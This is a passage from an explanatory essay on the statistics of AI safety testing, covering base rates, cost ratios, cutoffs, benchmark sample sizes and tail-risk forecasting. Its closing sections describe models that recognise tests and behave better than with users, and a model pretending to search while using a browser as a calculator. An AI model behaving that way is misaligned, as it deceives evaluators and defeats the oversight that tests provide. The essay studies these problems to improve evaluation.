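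These figures also describe the combined effect of every system over years, not the base rate for a particular model. If developers release 50 comparable models by 2030 and each is equally likely to cause the catastrophe, a 21.5% total is about 0.5% per model, and a 0.08% total is about 0.0016%. At a cost ratio of 1,000, the best cutoff on the 20-task test would be 4 with the first figure and 7 with the second, although a fair comparison would also give the larger catastrophe a larger ratio. The forecasts also depend on the decisions they might inform. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's respondents expected early disasters to lead to protective rules before a tenth of humanity died. If a forecast is low because people expect companies to halt dangerous models, a company can't cite it as a reason for not halting one.

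### The charge of false precision

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not use such probabilities at all. A forecaster can justify a probability by pointing to similar past events or by deriving it from a reliable theory. Astronomers can do both for asteroid strikes, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that links them to large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can do either for human extinction through AI, so any estimate is a guess. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the AI experts at the 75th percentile put the chance of extinction through AI by 2100 at 12%. The forecasting specialists' estimates ranged from practically zero at the 25th percentile to 1% at the 75th, so some participants' estimates differed by a factor of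 at least 100.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of argument in that tournament, with incentives to share the best arguments, did not materially move either side. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had been about equally accurate overall on the 38 short-term questions with answers by mid-2025, so track records do not identify the better judges either.

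Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that a track record could never show whether someone estimates rare dangers accurately. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability of an event, one of whom never reports anything below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of showing that the other forecaster is better. A person who overestimates rare dangers a thousandfold can therefore have an excellent record on everyday questions.

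This is a serious objection to any evaluator who puts an expert's 3% into the formula and announces a cutoff, but its force depends on the question. Narayanan and Kapoor are discussing extinction and public policy, and they accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. Whether a new model can carry out a particular kind of cyberattack is a much more ordinary question. The developer can look at how earlier models did and at what similar models from other companies can do. It still has to judge how often that capability would lead to serious harm, but under this definition of danger that judgement belongs to the cost ratio, so much of the uncertainty has only moved from one input to the other.

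A company that sets a cutoff without stating a base rate still implicitly assumes one. If it thinks a missed danger is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm and uses a cutoff of 5, it is acting as if between 0.04% and 0.26% of models were dangerous. The company may never have considered those figures and may be unable to defend them. A government that refuses to restrict models because the probabilities are unreliable also makes an implicit assumption about them, since its decision is right only if the danger is improbable enough.

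### Deciding with a range

Informed people defend different base rates, so we can run the calculation with each one. This table gives the best cutoff on the 20-task test for each combination.

| Base rate | Cost ratio 10 | Cost ratio 100 | Cost ratio 1,000 | Cost ratio 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 1% | 6 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 10% | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

A hundredfold disagreement over the base rate moves the cutoff by only about three tasks. At a cost ratio of 1,000, everyone in the table would halt a model that solves five or more tasks and release one that solves none or one. They would disagree only about models that solve two, three or four. The models they would all halt include 95% of the dangerous ones. However, 57% of acceptable models solve two to four tasks, so the disagreement still matters a great deal to developers.

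Some philosophers and statisticians think a person with little evidence should hold a whole range of probabilities, called imprecise probabilities, and should regard a verdict as settled only if it is best at every probability in the range. They would leave this case undecided, which reflects how little is known, but the company still has to do something with a model that solves three tasks. It could use the highest base rate in the range, which lets the most pessimistic person determine the decision. It could also collect more evidence, if it can wait, or release the model to a few users first.

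Another possibility is to average the estimates. Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk* treats the inputs to such a forecast as uncertain over several orders of magnitude and argues that this makes means misleading. His best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is about 1.6%, and he thinks the true figure is more likely than not below 3%. His argument against means is reasonable for describing what most experts believe, but not for making a single decision with fixed costs, because the expected cost of releasing a model depends only on the mean probability of danger, not on the rest of the spread. If 0.1% and 10% are equally credible base rates, their mean is about 5%, and the best cutoff at a cost ratio of 1,000 is 3. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 1%, which would give a cutoff of 4. The mean is the right choice, but it is largely determined by the highest estimates,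 which Narayanan and Kapoor have most reason to suspect.

Medical statisticians can compare tests without fixing the cost ratio by drawing a decision curve, which shows the net benefit of using a test at every action threshold, next to the net benefit of treating everyone and of treating no one. For AI systems, the net benefit would be the share of all models that are dangerous and halted, minus the share that are acceptable and halted, with the second share divided by the cost ratio. Each curve still depends on an assumed base rate, so an evaluator who is unsure of the rate should draw curves for several possible rates.

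For the 20-task test with a cutoff of 5 and a base rate of 10%, the curve lies above both blanket policies at cost ratios from 0.4 to 169. With a base rate of 0.1%, the range is about 45 to nearly 19,000. People who put the base rate between 0.1% and 10% and the cost ratio between 45 and 169 can therefore agree that using the test with this cutoff is better than halting everything or releasing everything. They may still disagree about whether 5 is the best cutoff.

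Richardson draws similar curves for weather forecasts. A yes-or-no forecast of rain five days ahead was useful only to users with a C/L between about 0.2 and 0.6. Probability forecasts helped a much wider range of users, because each could act at a different threshold. An AI developer helps regulators and customers in the same way when it publishes a model's score and likelihood ratio along with its verdict.

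Better evidence also reduces disagreement. With 40 independent tasks instead of 20, and a cost ratio of 1,000, people whose base rates span the same hundredfold range would disagree only about models that solve seven, eight or nine tasks. Only 9% of acceptable models and 1.5% of dangerous ones score in this disputed range, compared with 57% and 5% in the disputed range of the shorter test.

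## Better tests or a different cutoff: signal detection theory

The 40-task hacking test reduces disagreement because it separates dangerous models from acceptable ones more clearly than the 20-task test. Moving the cutoff can't improve that separation, since it only reduces false alarms by missing more dangers, or the reverse. Accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, doesn't distinguish the effect of a better test from that of a different cutoff.

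In the opening example, a company tested 1,000 models, 100 of them dangerous, and compared three cutoffs on the same test. Its verdicts were correct for 71% of the models with the lowest cutoff, 89% with the middle one and 93.5% with the highest. But the highest cutoff missed 47 of the 100 dangerous models, and releasing every model untested would have been right 90% of the time. Signal detection theory, which grew out of radar research, gives one number for how well a test distinguishes dangerous models from safe ones and another for where the cutoff lies.

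### Measuring discrimination and bias

The simplest version of the theory assumes that the scores of acceptable systems follow a bell curve, and that the scores of dangerous systems follow a curve of the same width, shifted upwards. Let the average acceptable score be 0 and measure everything in standard deviations. The average dangerous score is then the discriminability, d′. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, a cutoff at x gives

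false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(x), and miss rate = Φ(x − d′).

At a d′ of 0 the curves coincide and the test is worthless. At 1 they overlap heavily, and at 4 they barely touch.

An evaluator who knows a test's error rates can work backwards to d′. Let z be the inverse of Φ, which turns a share into a number of standard deviations. Then

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The middle cutoff in the example has a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Their z values are 0.84 and −1.28, so d′ is 0.84 − (−1.28), or 2.12. The other two cutoffs have the same d′. A second number, c, is the distance of the cutoff from the midpoint between the two averages, and it equals minus half the sum of the two z values. It is −0.58 for the lowest cutoff, 0.22 for the middle one and 0.99 for the highest. A judge with a higher c is more willing to release a system.

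Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, used these two numbers to measure how an operator's standing instructions about safety affect a language model. They tested 13 models on safe and unsafe requests and counted a refusal as a halt. Every model refused more readily when told to prioritise refusing than when told to prioritise answering, and the average c fell from 0.55 to 0.30. At a d′ of 2.4, typical of their results, that change raises refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to about 82%, and refusals of safe ones from 4% to nearly 7%. If a developer reported only the refusals of unsafe requests, the model would seem to have become better at recognising danger.

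The instructions had much smaller and less consistent effects on d′, which depended mainly on the model. Clearer instructions made models refuse more without reliably improving d′. The evidence is limited for the three most advanced models, which answered only 28 to 30 requests each. The method counts a safe partial answer to an unsafe request as a miss, which makes some models look worse than they are.

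Other adjustments change both discriminability and the cutoff. *Temperature*, for example, controls how random a model's output is, and *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) found that changing it had both effects on models answering factual questions. An evaluator who changes a setting therefore has to measure both error rates again before deciding what has improved.

### The best cutoff

Under the bell-curve assumption, a score of x has a likelihood ratio of exp(d′x − d′²/2). The best cutoff is the score at which this equals the odds that a system is acceptable divided by the cost ratio R. Kaivanto solves for x, which gives

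best cutoff = d′/2 + ln(odds of acceptable to dangerous / R) / d′.

The first term is the midpoint between the two averages. The second term lowers the cutoff when missed dangers are much worse than false alarms and raises it when dangerous systems are rare. Each tenfold increase in the weight given to a missed danger relative to a false alarm lowers the cutoff by 2.3/d′ standard deviations, so the cutoff moves furthest when the test is poor.

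Suppose that half of all systems are dangerous and a missed danger is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. This table gives the best cutoff for tests of different quality and the total harm from errors over 1,000 systems, where a false alarm counts as 1. Halting all 1,000 would result in a total harm of 500.

| d′ | Best cutoff | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.11 | over 99.99% | under 0.0001% | 500 |
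| 2 | −1.30 | 90% | 0.05% | 476 |
| 3 | −0.04 | 51% | 0.12% | 317 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 20% | 0.08% | 140 |
| 5 | 1.58 | 6% | 0.03% | 44 |

With a d′ of 2, the company halts 90% of acceptable systems and does only 5% better than if it had halted everything. With a d′ of 4, it halts 20% of them. The miss rate rises slightly from 0.05%, because at a d′ of 2 the company was halting nearly everything, including nearly every dangerous system. To avoid that rise, it can keep the miss rate at 0.05% and halt 24% of acceptable systems.

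At this cost ratio, better tests mostly benefit the developers and users of acceptable systems. The low cutoff already protected the public well, but it did so by flagging many acceptable systems as dangerous. Developers therefore have a strong reason to pay for better tests, but only if someone holds them to the right cutoff. At a cost ratio of 1, the best cutoff is the midpoint, and raising d′ from 2 to 4 cuts both error rates from 16% to 2.3%.

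A better test does not make up for a badly placed cutoff. If the company leaves its cutoff at the midpoint when the cost ratio is 100, its errors cost about 8,000 with a d′ of 2 and 1,150 with a d′ of 4. Even 1,150 is more than twice the cost of using the poorer test with a well-placed cutoff, or of halting everything. Moving a cutoff takes almost no work, while doubling d′ by repetition takes four times as many independent tasks, since d′ grows with the square root of their number. The hacking test has a d′ of about 3.4 with 20 tasks and a cutoff of 5, and about 4.7 with 40 tasks.

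### How people set cutoffs

For decades, psychologists have compared people's cutoffs with those of an "ideal observer", who makes the best possible use of imperfect evidence. People usually move their cutoffs in the right direction but not far enough.

In *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026) showed 319 people recruited online two squares of dots for 0.3 seconds and asked which square had more. In some trials, a correct answer on one side earned three points instead of one. In others, the screen told participants that one side was three times as likely to be correct. To earn the most points, participants should have shifted their cutoff by the same amount in both cases. They moved their typical cutoff about 70% to 79% of that distance for the stated base rates, but only 28% to 41% for the rewards. Many earlier experiments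 had also found that people respond less to rewards than to base rates.

The base-rate result is harder to interpret because the favoured side was actually correct in only 66% of trials, about twice as often as the other. Against that rate, participants moved slightly too far. But they got no feedback, so the figure they were given is the fairer standard.

The reward result is the worrying one for AI safety, where the cost ratio may be far larger than three. Nobody knows whether people would fall short of the best cutoff by the same proportion at a ratio of 100. If a reviewer with a d′ of 2 and even odds moved only a third of the way from the midpoint to the best cutoff at that ratio, the miss rate would be 3.9%, about 80 times the 0.05% rate at the best cutoff. The reviewer might well feel very cautious, because they would still be halting 41% of acceptable systems.

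People also set worse cutoffs when the evidence is weak. *Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components during perceptual decision-making in autism* reports that participants' cutoffs were further from the best ones when the images had less contrast, and that this was equally true of both groups. One possible reason is that, under the formula, a lower d′ requires a larger shift in the cutoff.

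*Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* reviews several explanations for why people move their cutoffs too little. They may misjudge the base rate, the costs or how similar the two kinds of item are. They may also estimate the lowest and highest scores they are likely to see and put the cutoff somewhere between them. This last explanation did better than two others in one comparison. A safety team that did this with benchmark scores would set a moderate-looking cutoff whatever the cost ratio was.

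Replacing the reviewer with a language model does not remove the problem. In *Represented but misread* (2026), a prompt told models that either 20% or 80% of the texts were written by AI, and the models then judged each text. In 48 of 72 comparisons, the higher figure moved the model's cutoff towards answering "AI". In the other 24, the model gave nearly the same answer to every text. In five of six model families, the training that turns a raw model into an assistant moved it from giving the stated base rate too little weight to giving it too much. Developers that use people or models as judges would do better to collect scores from them and calculate the cutoff separately.

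### Stop, wait or go

Kaivanto describes two extreme cases in which one kind of error is so much worse than the other that hardly any score could change the verdict. He recommends that a regulator stop the AI product at once in one case and let it go ahead in the other. Between these extremes, he recommends waiting and monitoring the product.

If neither error is infinitely bad, some score could always change the verdict, so the regulator has to choose how small a chance of this to ignore. In Kaivanto's illustration, the regulator stops the product immediately when, even among acceptable products, only about 0.4% would score below the best cutoff. At even odds, a missed danger must then be about 23 times as bad as a false alarm if d′ is 1, 1,500 times if it is 2 and 120 million times if it is 4. For an immediate go-ahead, a false alarm must be worse than a missed danger by the same factors.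 Extreme verdicts therefore go from common to rare as the science gets stronger.

The recommendation for the middle range doesn't quite follow from the formula. A cutoff in the middle means the test result matters, and a regulator that already has the result can act on it today. Waiting is worthwhile only if better evidence is likely to arrive and the delay would not do too much harm. Kaivanto partly allows for this by adding the value of deciding later, with a higher d′, to the cost of wrongly letting a product through.

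Kaivanto expects polarisation when people distrust the tests, and in this model complete distrust means treating d′ as 0. Suppose one group thinks missed dangers are 1.5 times as bad as false alarms, and another thinks the reverse. At even odds and a d′ of 2, they disagree about only 10% of systems. If both groups treat d′ as 0, the first wants to stop every system and the second wants to release every system, although neither has changed its view of how bad each error is. On this account, a regulator's excellent tests produce little public agreement until people believe the results. Real groups may be less extreme than the model predicts, because people in experiments shift their cutoffs too little when evidence is weak.

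Kaivanto also insists that nobody can say whether precaution is justified without naming the precaution, because each measure has its own costs of error. Take the test with a d′ of 4, even odds and a cost ratio of 100 for halting. Suppose a filter would prevent half the harm from a dangerous system, and adding it to an acceptable system would cost a twentieth as much as halting that system. The cost ratio for the filter is 1,000, so the company should add it at any score above about 0.27. Halting would prevent the other half of the harm too, but because it costs 20 times as much when the system is acceptable, it becomes the better choice only above about 1.0. A company that considers only halting or releasing would use a cutoff of 0.85 and overlook the filter, which is the best choice for scores between about 0.27 and 1.0.

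### Whether sandboxes suit general-purpose models

A regulatory sandbox is a trial in which a firm tests a new product under a regulator's supervision, usually for about six months and on a limited scale. Britain's financial regulator popularised the term in 2016, and Kaivanto cites a count of 142 active sandboxes worldwide in 2024. In his model, the limits on time and scale keep the cost ratio out of the extreme range, and the regulator learns from the trial about the product's dangers and the costs of error.

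The second purpose is easier to defend than the first. A trial with 1% of a product's eventual users might cut the expected harm from a dangerous product to 1% of what a full release would cause, but it would also cut the benefits lost by wrongly refusing an acceptable product. If both fall in proportion, the ratio of harm to lost benefit stays the same. A sandbox lowers that ratio only if harm falls faster than benefit, for example because the regulator admits trustworthy users or can stop the trial before the damage spreads.

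Kaivanto argues that sandboxes can work for particular applications of AI but not for general-purpose models. Britain's medicines regulator runs a sandbox for AI medical devices, and it can list who will use each device and what happens if the device fails. A general-purpose model has an open-ended set of uses. Careless users may misuse it, criminals may look for harmful uses its developer never imagined, and people may combine it with other tools. Nobody can list all the possible errors, which makes it impossible to calculate how much harm they would do.

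European law has so far taken a similar approach. Each EU country must have an AI sandbox by 2 August 2027, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament briefing on the law's timetable. In 2026 the EU also allowed its AI Office to open an EU-wide sandbox for systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group. The European Commission expects this sandbox to start in 2028. It would cover the systems and not the underlying models, but these systems include general-purpose chatbots, which have nearly as many uses as the models behind them.

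Kaivanto is right that the costs are unknown, but a regulator doesn't need exact costs to know that it is in the middle range. With a d′ of 2 and a base rate of 1%, that range runs from a cost ratio of about 0.07 to nearly 150,000. The regulator does need a more precise estimate of the ratio to choose a cutoff. At a ratio of 1 it should halt about one acceptable system in 2,000, and at 100,000 it should halt more than 99% of them. A regulator that decides without a sandbox needs the same estimate and has less evidence. Kaivanto's argument therefore applies to any confident use of the formula for general-purpose models, with or without supervised trials.

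A more serious objection to such trials is that criminals won't reveal their plans to a regulator. A sandbox with vetted users can expose accidents and careless use, but regulators will learn little from it about deliberate misuse, which is one of the main reasons to fear a general-purpose model.

### The assumptions behind the numbers

Kaivanto assumes that someone has estimated the costs without bias and for society as a whole. He accepts that in practice opposing interest groups would dispute the costs, the score distributions and the regulator's tolerance for surprise. Estimating the costs is a large problem, but a regulator can at least repeat the calculation with several cost ratios.

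The assumption that both groups' scores are equally spread is easier to overlook, and Kaivanto says that he makes it purely for mathematical convenience. But it can change the verdict. If the scores of dangerous systems are twice as spread out as those of acceptable ones, a company that uses the test with a d′ of 4 and keeps its cutoff at 0.85 misses 5.8% of dangerous systems instead of 0.08%. Moving the cutoff doesn't solve this. At even odds and a cost ratio of 100, the company should release a system only if its score has a likelihood ratio below 0.01, and with these unequal spreads no score has a ratio below 0.035. The company should therefore halt every system, whereas with equal spreads it could have released 80% of acceptable ones.

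In that case, a very low score is also a sign of danger, because acceptable systems almost never score that low, while the widely scattered dangerous ones sometimes do. Unequal spreads don't always cause this problem. In the 20-task hacking test, the scores of dangerous models are about 1.6 times as spread out as those of acceptable ones, but the likelihood ratio rises with every solved task, so a single cutoff is still best.

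Evaluators can check the assumption by calculating d′ at several cutoffs, because d′ should be the same at each one if the assumption holds. For the hacking test, d′ falls from 3.5 at a cutoff of 7 to 3.1 at a cutoff of 3. The check requires scores from many systems already known to be dangerous, especially those that score unusually low, and AI evaluators have very few such scores.

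## What a clean test result shows about rare dangers

The dangerous models in the hacking test solve 40% of their tasks, so even a test of 20 tasks exposes most of these models. But many of the behaviours that people fear most would appear only once in thousands of uses. Tests for such behaviours usually find nothing dangerous, and how much such a clean result shows depends heavily on the number of trials.

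If a model misbehaves with probability p in each of n independent trials, its chance of a clean result is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Statisticians therefore treat 3/n as a 95% upper bound on the rate of an event that never happened in n trials, and call this the rule of three. For a clean result on 520 prompts, the exact bound is 0.57%, or one in 174. At that rate, a model answering a million similar prompts a day would misbehave about 5,700 times.

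A more cautious formula can make the same result look much worse. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a way to certify AI systems for regulators, uses a general bound, Hoeffding's inequality. For 520 clean trials, that bound is 5.4%, more than nine times the exact one. The paper acknowledges that developers might have to retrain or abandon models that are safe enough. The formula would cause these false alarms, and the exact bound avoids them without weakening the guarantee.

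### From a cost ratio to a number of prompts

An upper bound does not settle whether to release the model. To get to a decision, Kaur compares two possible harm rates, the harm rate being the share of prompts on which a model misbehaves. A dangerous model has a rate of p, and an acceptable one has half that rate, because a 50% reduction is what safety reports most often claim. The likelihood ratio of a clean result on n prompts is then

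((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))^n, or roughly e^(−np/2).

With 520 prompts and a p of 1 in 1,000, the ratio is 0.77, so a clean result cuts the odds of danger by less than a quarter. To get below the action threshold, Kaur's regulator with a cost ratio of 100 and even odds needs a hundredfold cut. Solving for n gives

n ≈ 2 × ln(cost ratio × odds of danger before the test) / p.

| Harm rate of a dangerous model | Cost ratio 100, even odds | Cost ratio 100, base rate 10% | Cost ratio 1,000, even odds |
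|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 915 prompts | 480 | 1,370 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,200 | 4,800 | 13,800 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92,000 | 48,000 | 138,000 |

The size of the test depends far more on the harm rate than on how bad a missed danger is relative to a false alarm. If the harm is ten times rarer, the regulator needs ten times as many prompts, but if a missed danger is ten times worse, the regulator needs only 50% more. People who disagree about how bad each error is can therefore nearly agree on the number of prompts.

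Each column keeps the cost ratio fixed as the harm gets rarer. If a model misbehaves a hundredth as often, each incident must be a hundred times worse to do the same total damage. The bottom row therefore suits catastrophic misuse but not rude answers.

Kaur's figures are also minimums. An acceptable model with a harm rate of 1 in 200 fails four or five times in 915 prompts on average and has a 1% chance of a clean result, so a regulator who insisted on one would wrongly halt 99% of such models. With 5,000 prompts, a regulator who weighed the two errors the same way and assumed the same odds could allow up to 29 failures. About 82% of these acceptable models would then pass, along with fewer than one in a thousand dangerous ones. If acceptable models never misbehave, they all get a clean result, and about 460 prompts are enough.

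### When one failure outweighs a clean result

Kaur also compares a clean result with a single observed failure. These are the likelihood ratios for a test of 520 prompts.

| Harm rate of a dangerous model | Clean result | Exactly one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 1 in 200 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.97 | 1.95 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.997 | 1.995 |

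The clean result is stronger evidence than the single failure only at harm rates above about 1 in 750. This threshold falls as the test grows, to about 7 in a million with 100,000 prompts.

At the top of the table, a clean result does not cancel out a single failure, because both are evidence that the model is acceptable. At a harm rate of 1 in 100, a dangerous model fails about five times in 520 prompts and an acceptable one between two and three times. One failure is fewer than either would usually produce, so it is more likely to come from the acceptable model. The two results point in opposite directions, with the clean one stronger, only at harm rates between about 1 in 750 and 1 in 375.

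For rarer harms, a clean result hardly changes the odds of danger, and a failure only roughly doubles them because Kaur's acceptable models misbehave half as often as dangerous ones. If the question is whether a model can do something at all, such as design a working pathogen, an acceptable model never does it, and a single reproduced success is close to proof. When testers wrongly report such a success only 1% of the time, its likelihood ratio is about 100. A clean result on ordinary prompts is weak evidence that a model lacks the capability, since a capable model may rarely show it unless someone elicits it.

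### How eight test suites compare

Kaur applied these calculations to eight widely used test suites, which contain between 250 and 2,100 prompts. Suppose a company releases every model that gets a clean result. If dangerous models misbehave once in 100 prompts on average, a suite needs 299 prompts to keep the miss rate below 5%, and seven of the eight are large enough. If they misbehave once in 1,000, the company would miss 59% of the dangerous models with AdvBench, which has 520 prompts, and 73% with StrongREJECT, which has 313. Keeping the miss rate below 5% would then take about 3,000 prompts, more than any of the suites has.

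Developers also use these suites to show that a new model is safer than an old one, which is harder. If the old model misbehaves on 1% of prompts and the new one on 0.5%, the chance of detecting the improvement ranges from 15% with the smallest suite to 59% with the largest. An 80% chance requires about 3,700 prompts for each model. If the rates are 8% and 4% instead, half of the suites are large enough to give an 80% chance.

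Kaur took only the size of each suite and assumed the harm rates, so the audit is less damning than it may seem. Two of the suites don't try to provoke harm. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless requests that test whether a model refuses too readily, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. The figures show what a suite of a given size could establish about rare harm, and any developer can calculate them before running a test.

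### Sharper tests instead of longer ones

A test with ordinary prompts needs so many trials because dangerous and acceptable models respond alike to nearly all of those prompts. The better of Kaur's two invented red-team campaigns succeeds against most dangerous models and few acceptable ones. If it fails once, that is as strong evidence against danger as a clean result on 4,400 prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. Three failures cut the odds of danger more than a hundredfold. The other campaign succeeds almost as often against acceptable models as against dangerous ones, so it would have to fail 12 times to do the same.

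When the numbers are this small, evaluators are tempted to count trials too generously. An expert who sends a hundred messages, adapting each to the model's last reply, has completed one trial. A second trial requires a different person who starts again without the first person's notes. The evaluator also needs to know how often this kind of testing detects the capability in a model that definitely has it. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never publish this detection rate. Even when the rate is known, it is too optimistic if the tested model behaves better when it recognises a test. According to Transformer, Apollo Research gave little weight to the low misbehaviour rates it found in GPT-6 Astra for this reason.

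Testers can also reduce the number of trials they need by splitting a long task into stages and starting the model from a prepared position at each one. Google DeepMind researchers did this with two Gemini 1.0 models, which failed all ten attempts at each of four stages. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, calculated what 40 such failures establish about an agent that keeps trying. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the results establish with 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task within 185 stage attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, they establish the same limit for only 10 stage attempts.

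Many real tasks are closer to the second case, since an attacker who has stolen a password still has it if the next step fails. Both figures also assume that an agent that reaches a stage by itself does no better there than one that starts there, which the test cannot check. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite earlier work in which estimates from separate stages were sometimes too low.

### Prompts that are too alike or too unlike real use

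These sample sizes are for independent prompts, but testers often write many variants of one template. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 variants and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. A suite of 520 prompts is equivalent to about 153 independent prompts, and the upper bound after a clean result rises from 0.57% to about 2%.

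Developers' reports do not always contain enough information for this correction. In Anthropic's report on Claude 2, four of 328 test prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. But the testers collected five responses to each prompt, and the report doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. Users receive single responses, so that number is what matters for deciding whether to release the model.

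The more serious problem is that test prompts may not resemble real use. A clean result limits the harm rate only for prompts like those in the test, and adding more prompts of the same kind does not fix this. Kaur compared the prompts in two test suites with 9,089 questions that people had asked chatbots. On a standard measure of similarity in wording, the test prompts scored about 0.18 against one another and 0.06 against the real questions. The comparison covers only ordinary use, so the suites could still resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks that could be used to check this.

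Small changes in wording can make a harmful answer far more likely. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models that would answer them. Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance with the worst rewording. A tester who tried only the original wording would almost certainly have recorded a clean result.

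### Forecasting from small tests

A clean result leaves out how close the model came to misbehaving on each prompt, which may vary widely. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this information to predict failures across far more prompts than they tested. For each test prompt, they calculated the probability that the model would give a particular harmful answer, such as instructions for making chlorine gas. They converted each probability q to a score of −ln(−ln q). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above a given value falls roughly in a straight line as that value rises. They fitted this line to the ten highest scores and extended it to estimate how high the worst prompt in 10,000 or more would score.

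Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast the highest probability of a harmful answer to any single prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 new ones. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Some errors were much larger, so the typical error, averaged on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was off by a factor of about 250 and was too low 72% of the time. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer in up to 500,000 prompts. With 1,000 test prompts, the typical error in that forecast was a factor of about 20.

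Such forecasts are far more informative than a clean result alone, but a developer would need a wide safety margin to rely on them. Jones and colleagues also drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, while attackers who adapt to a model will also use prompts from outside it.

The method requires a probability for each prompt, and sampling answers until a rare one turns up takes a lot of computation. Angell and colleagues reduced that computation by a factor of 10 to 20. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers common, then weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. With 500 answers, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The technique requires access to the model's weights, so outside evaluators usually cannot use it on commercial models.

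Testing only one answer per request can miss harmful answers that a model gives less often. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave only its most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. Across 10,000 sampled answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Part of that rise may be false alarms from the automated judge. If a judge mislabels one in 10,000 harmless answers as harmful, it will flag about 63% of requests for which all 10,000 answers were harmless.

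Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of extreme behaviour without using the model's weights. They search for steadily more extreme behaviour and multiply the probabilities of the steps, so three steps of one in ten make one in a thousand. As few as 200 evaluations were enough. However, they studied only overlong and repetitive answers to artificially generated prompts, and they warn that their probabilities don't estimate how often the behaviour would occur in real use.

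The best check against real use is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took real conversations with an earlier model, had a new model write the next reply, and counted cases of 20 kinds of misbehaviour to forecast how often users would encounter each. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rates found after release. The worst was for using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, which they forecast at 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4 and found at 35.2.

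Twelve of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high. Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation was more useful for the categories that matter most to a developer deciding on a release, those whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It beat the assumption of no change in 8 of those 11 categories.

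Even this method will usually miss the rarest dangers. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. OpenAI considers targeted tests better for rare but severe risks. Those tests still need to trigger failures in dangerous models but not in acceptable ones.

Targeted tests, though, only cover dangers that somebody has thought of. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the chance that the next session will reveal a kind of failure nobody has seen before. The bound falls as new kinds appear less often. Li and colleagues tried this on records of coding agents at work, whose failures they had sorted into 538 kinds, and needed 3,045 sessions on average to bring the bound below 10%. The bound counts every unseen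 kind equally, so a developer that achieves a low bound may have found most of the common minor failures and still know nothing about a rare catastrophe.

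## Evidence from developers and models that benefit from passing

The calculations so far assume that a model's test result depends only on its quality and on chance. But a language model may recognise a test and behave better in it than it would with users, and its developer usually earns money only if the model passes. Either of these can make a pass much weaker evidence of safety.

### When dangerous models recognise the test

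On the 20-task hacking test with a cutoff of 5, 95.7% of acceptable models pass and so do 5.1% of dangerous ones. A pass therefore cuts the odds of danger about 19-fold. Now suppose that half of the dangerous models recognise the test and always pass, while the rest still pass 5.1% of the time. The miss rate rises to about 53%, and a pass cuts the odds only 1.8-fold. If s is the share of dangerous models that always pass in this way, and m is the miss rate for the others, then

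overall miss rate = s + (1 − s) × m.

The last column of this table assumes a base rate of 10%.

| Dangerous models that recognise the test and always pass | Miss rate | A pass divides the odds of danger by | Passing models that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1% | 19 | 0.6% |
| 1% | 6.0% | 16 | 0.7% |
| 5% | 9.8% | 9.7 | 1.1% |
| 10% | 14.6% | 6.6 | 1.7% |
| 50% | 53% | 1.8 | 5.8% |

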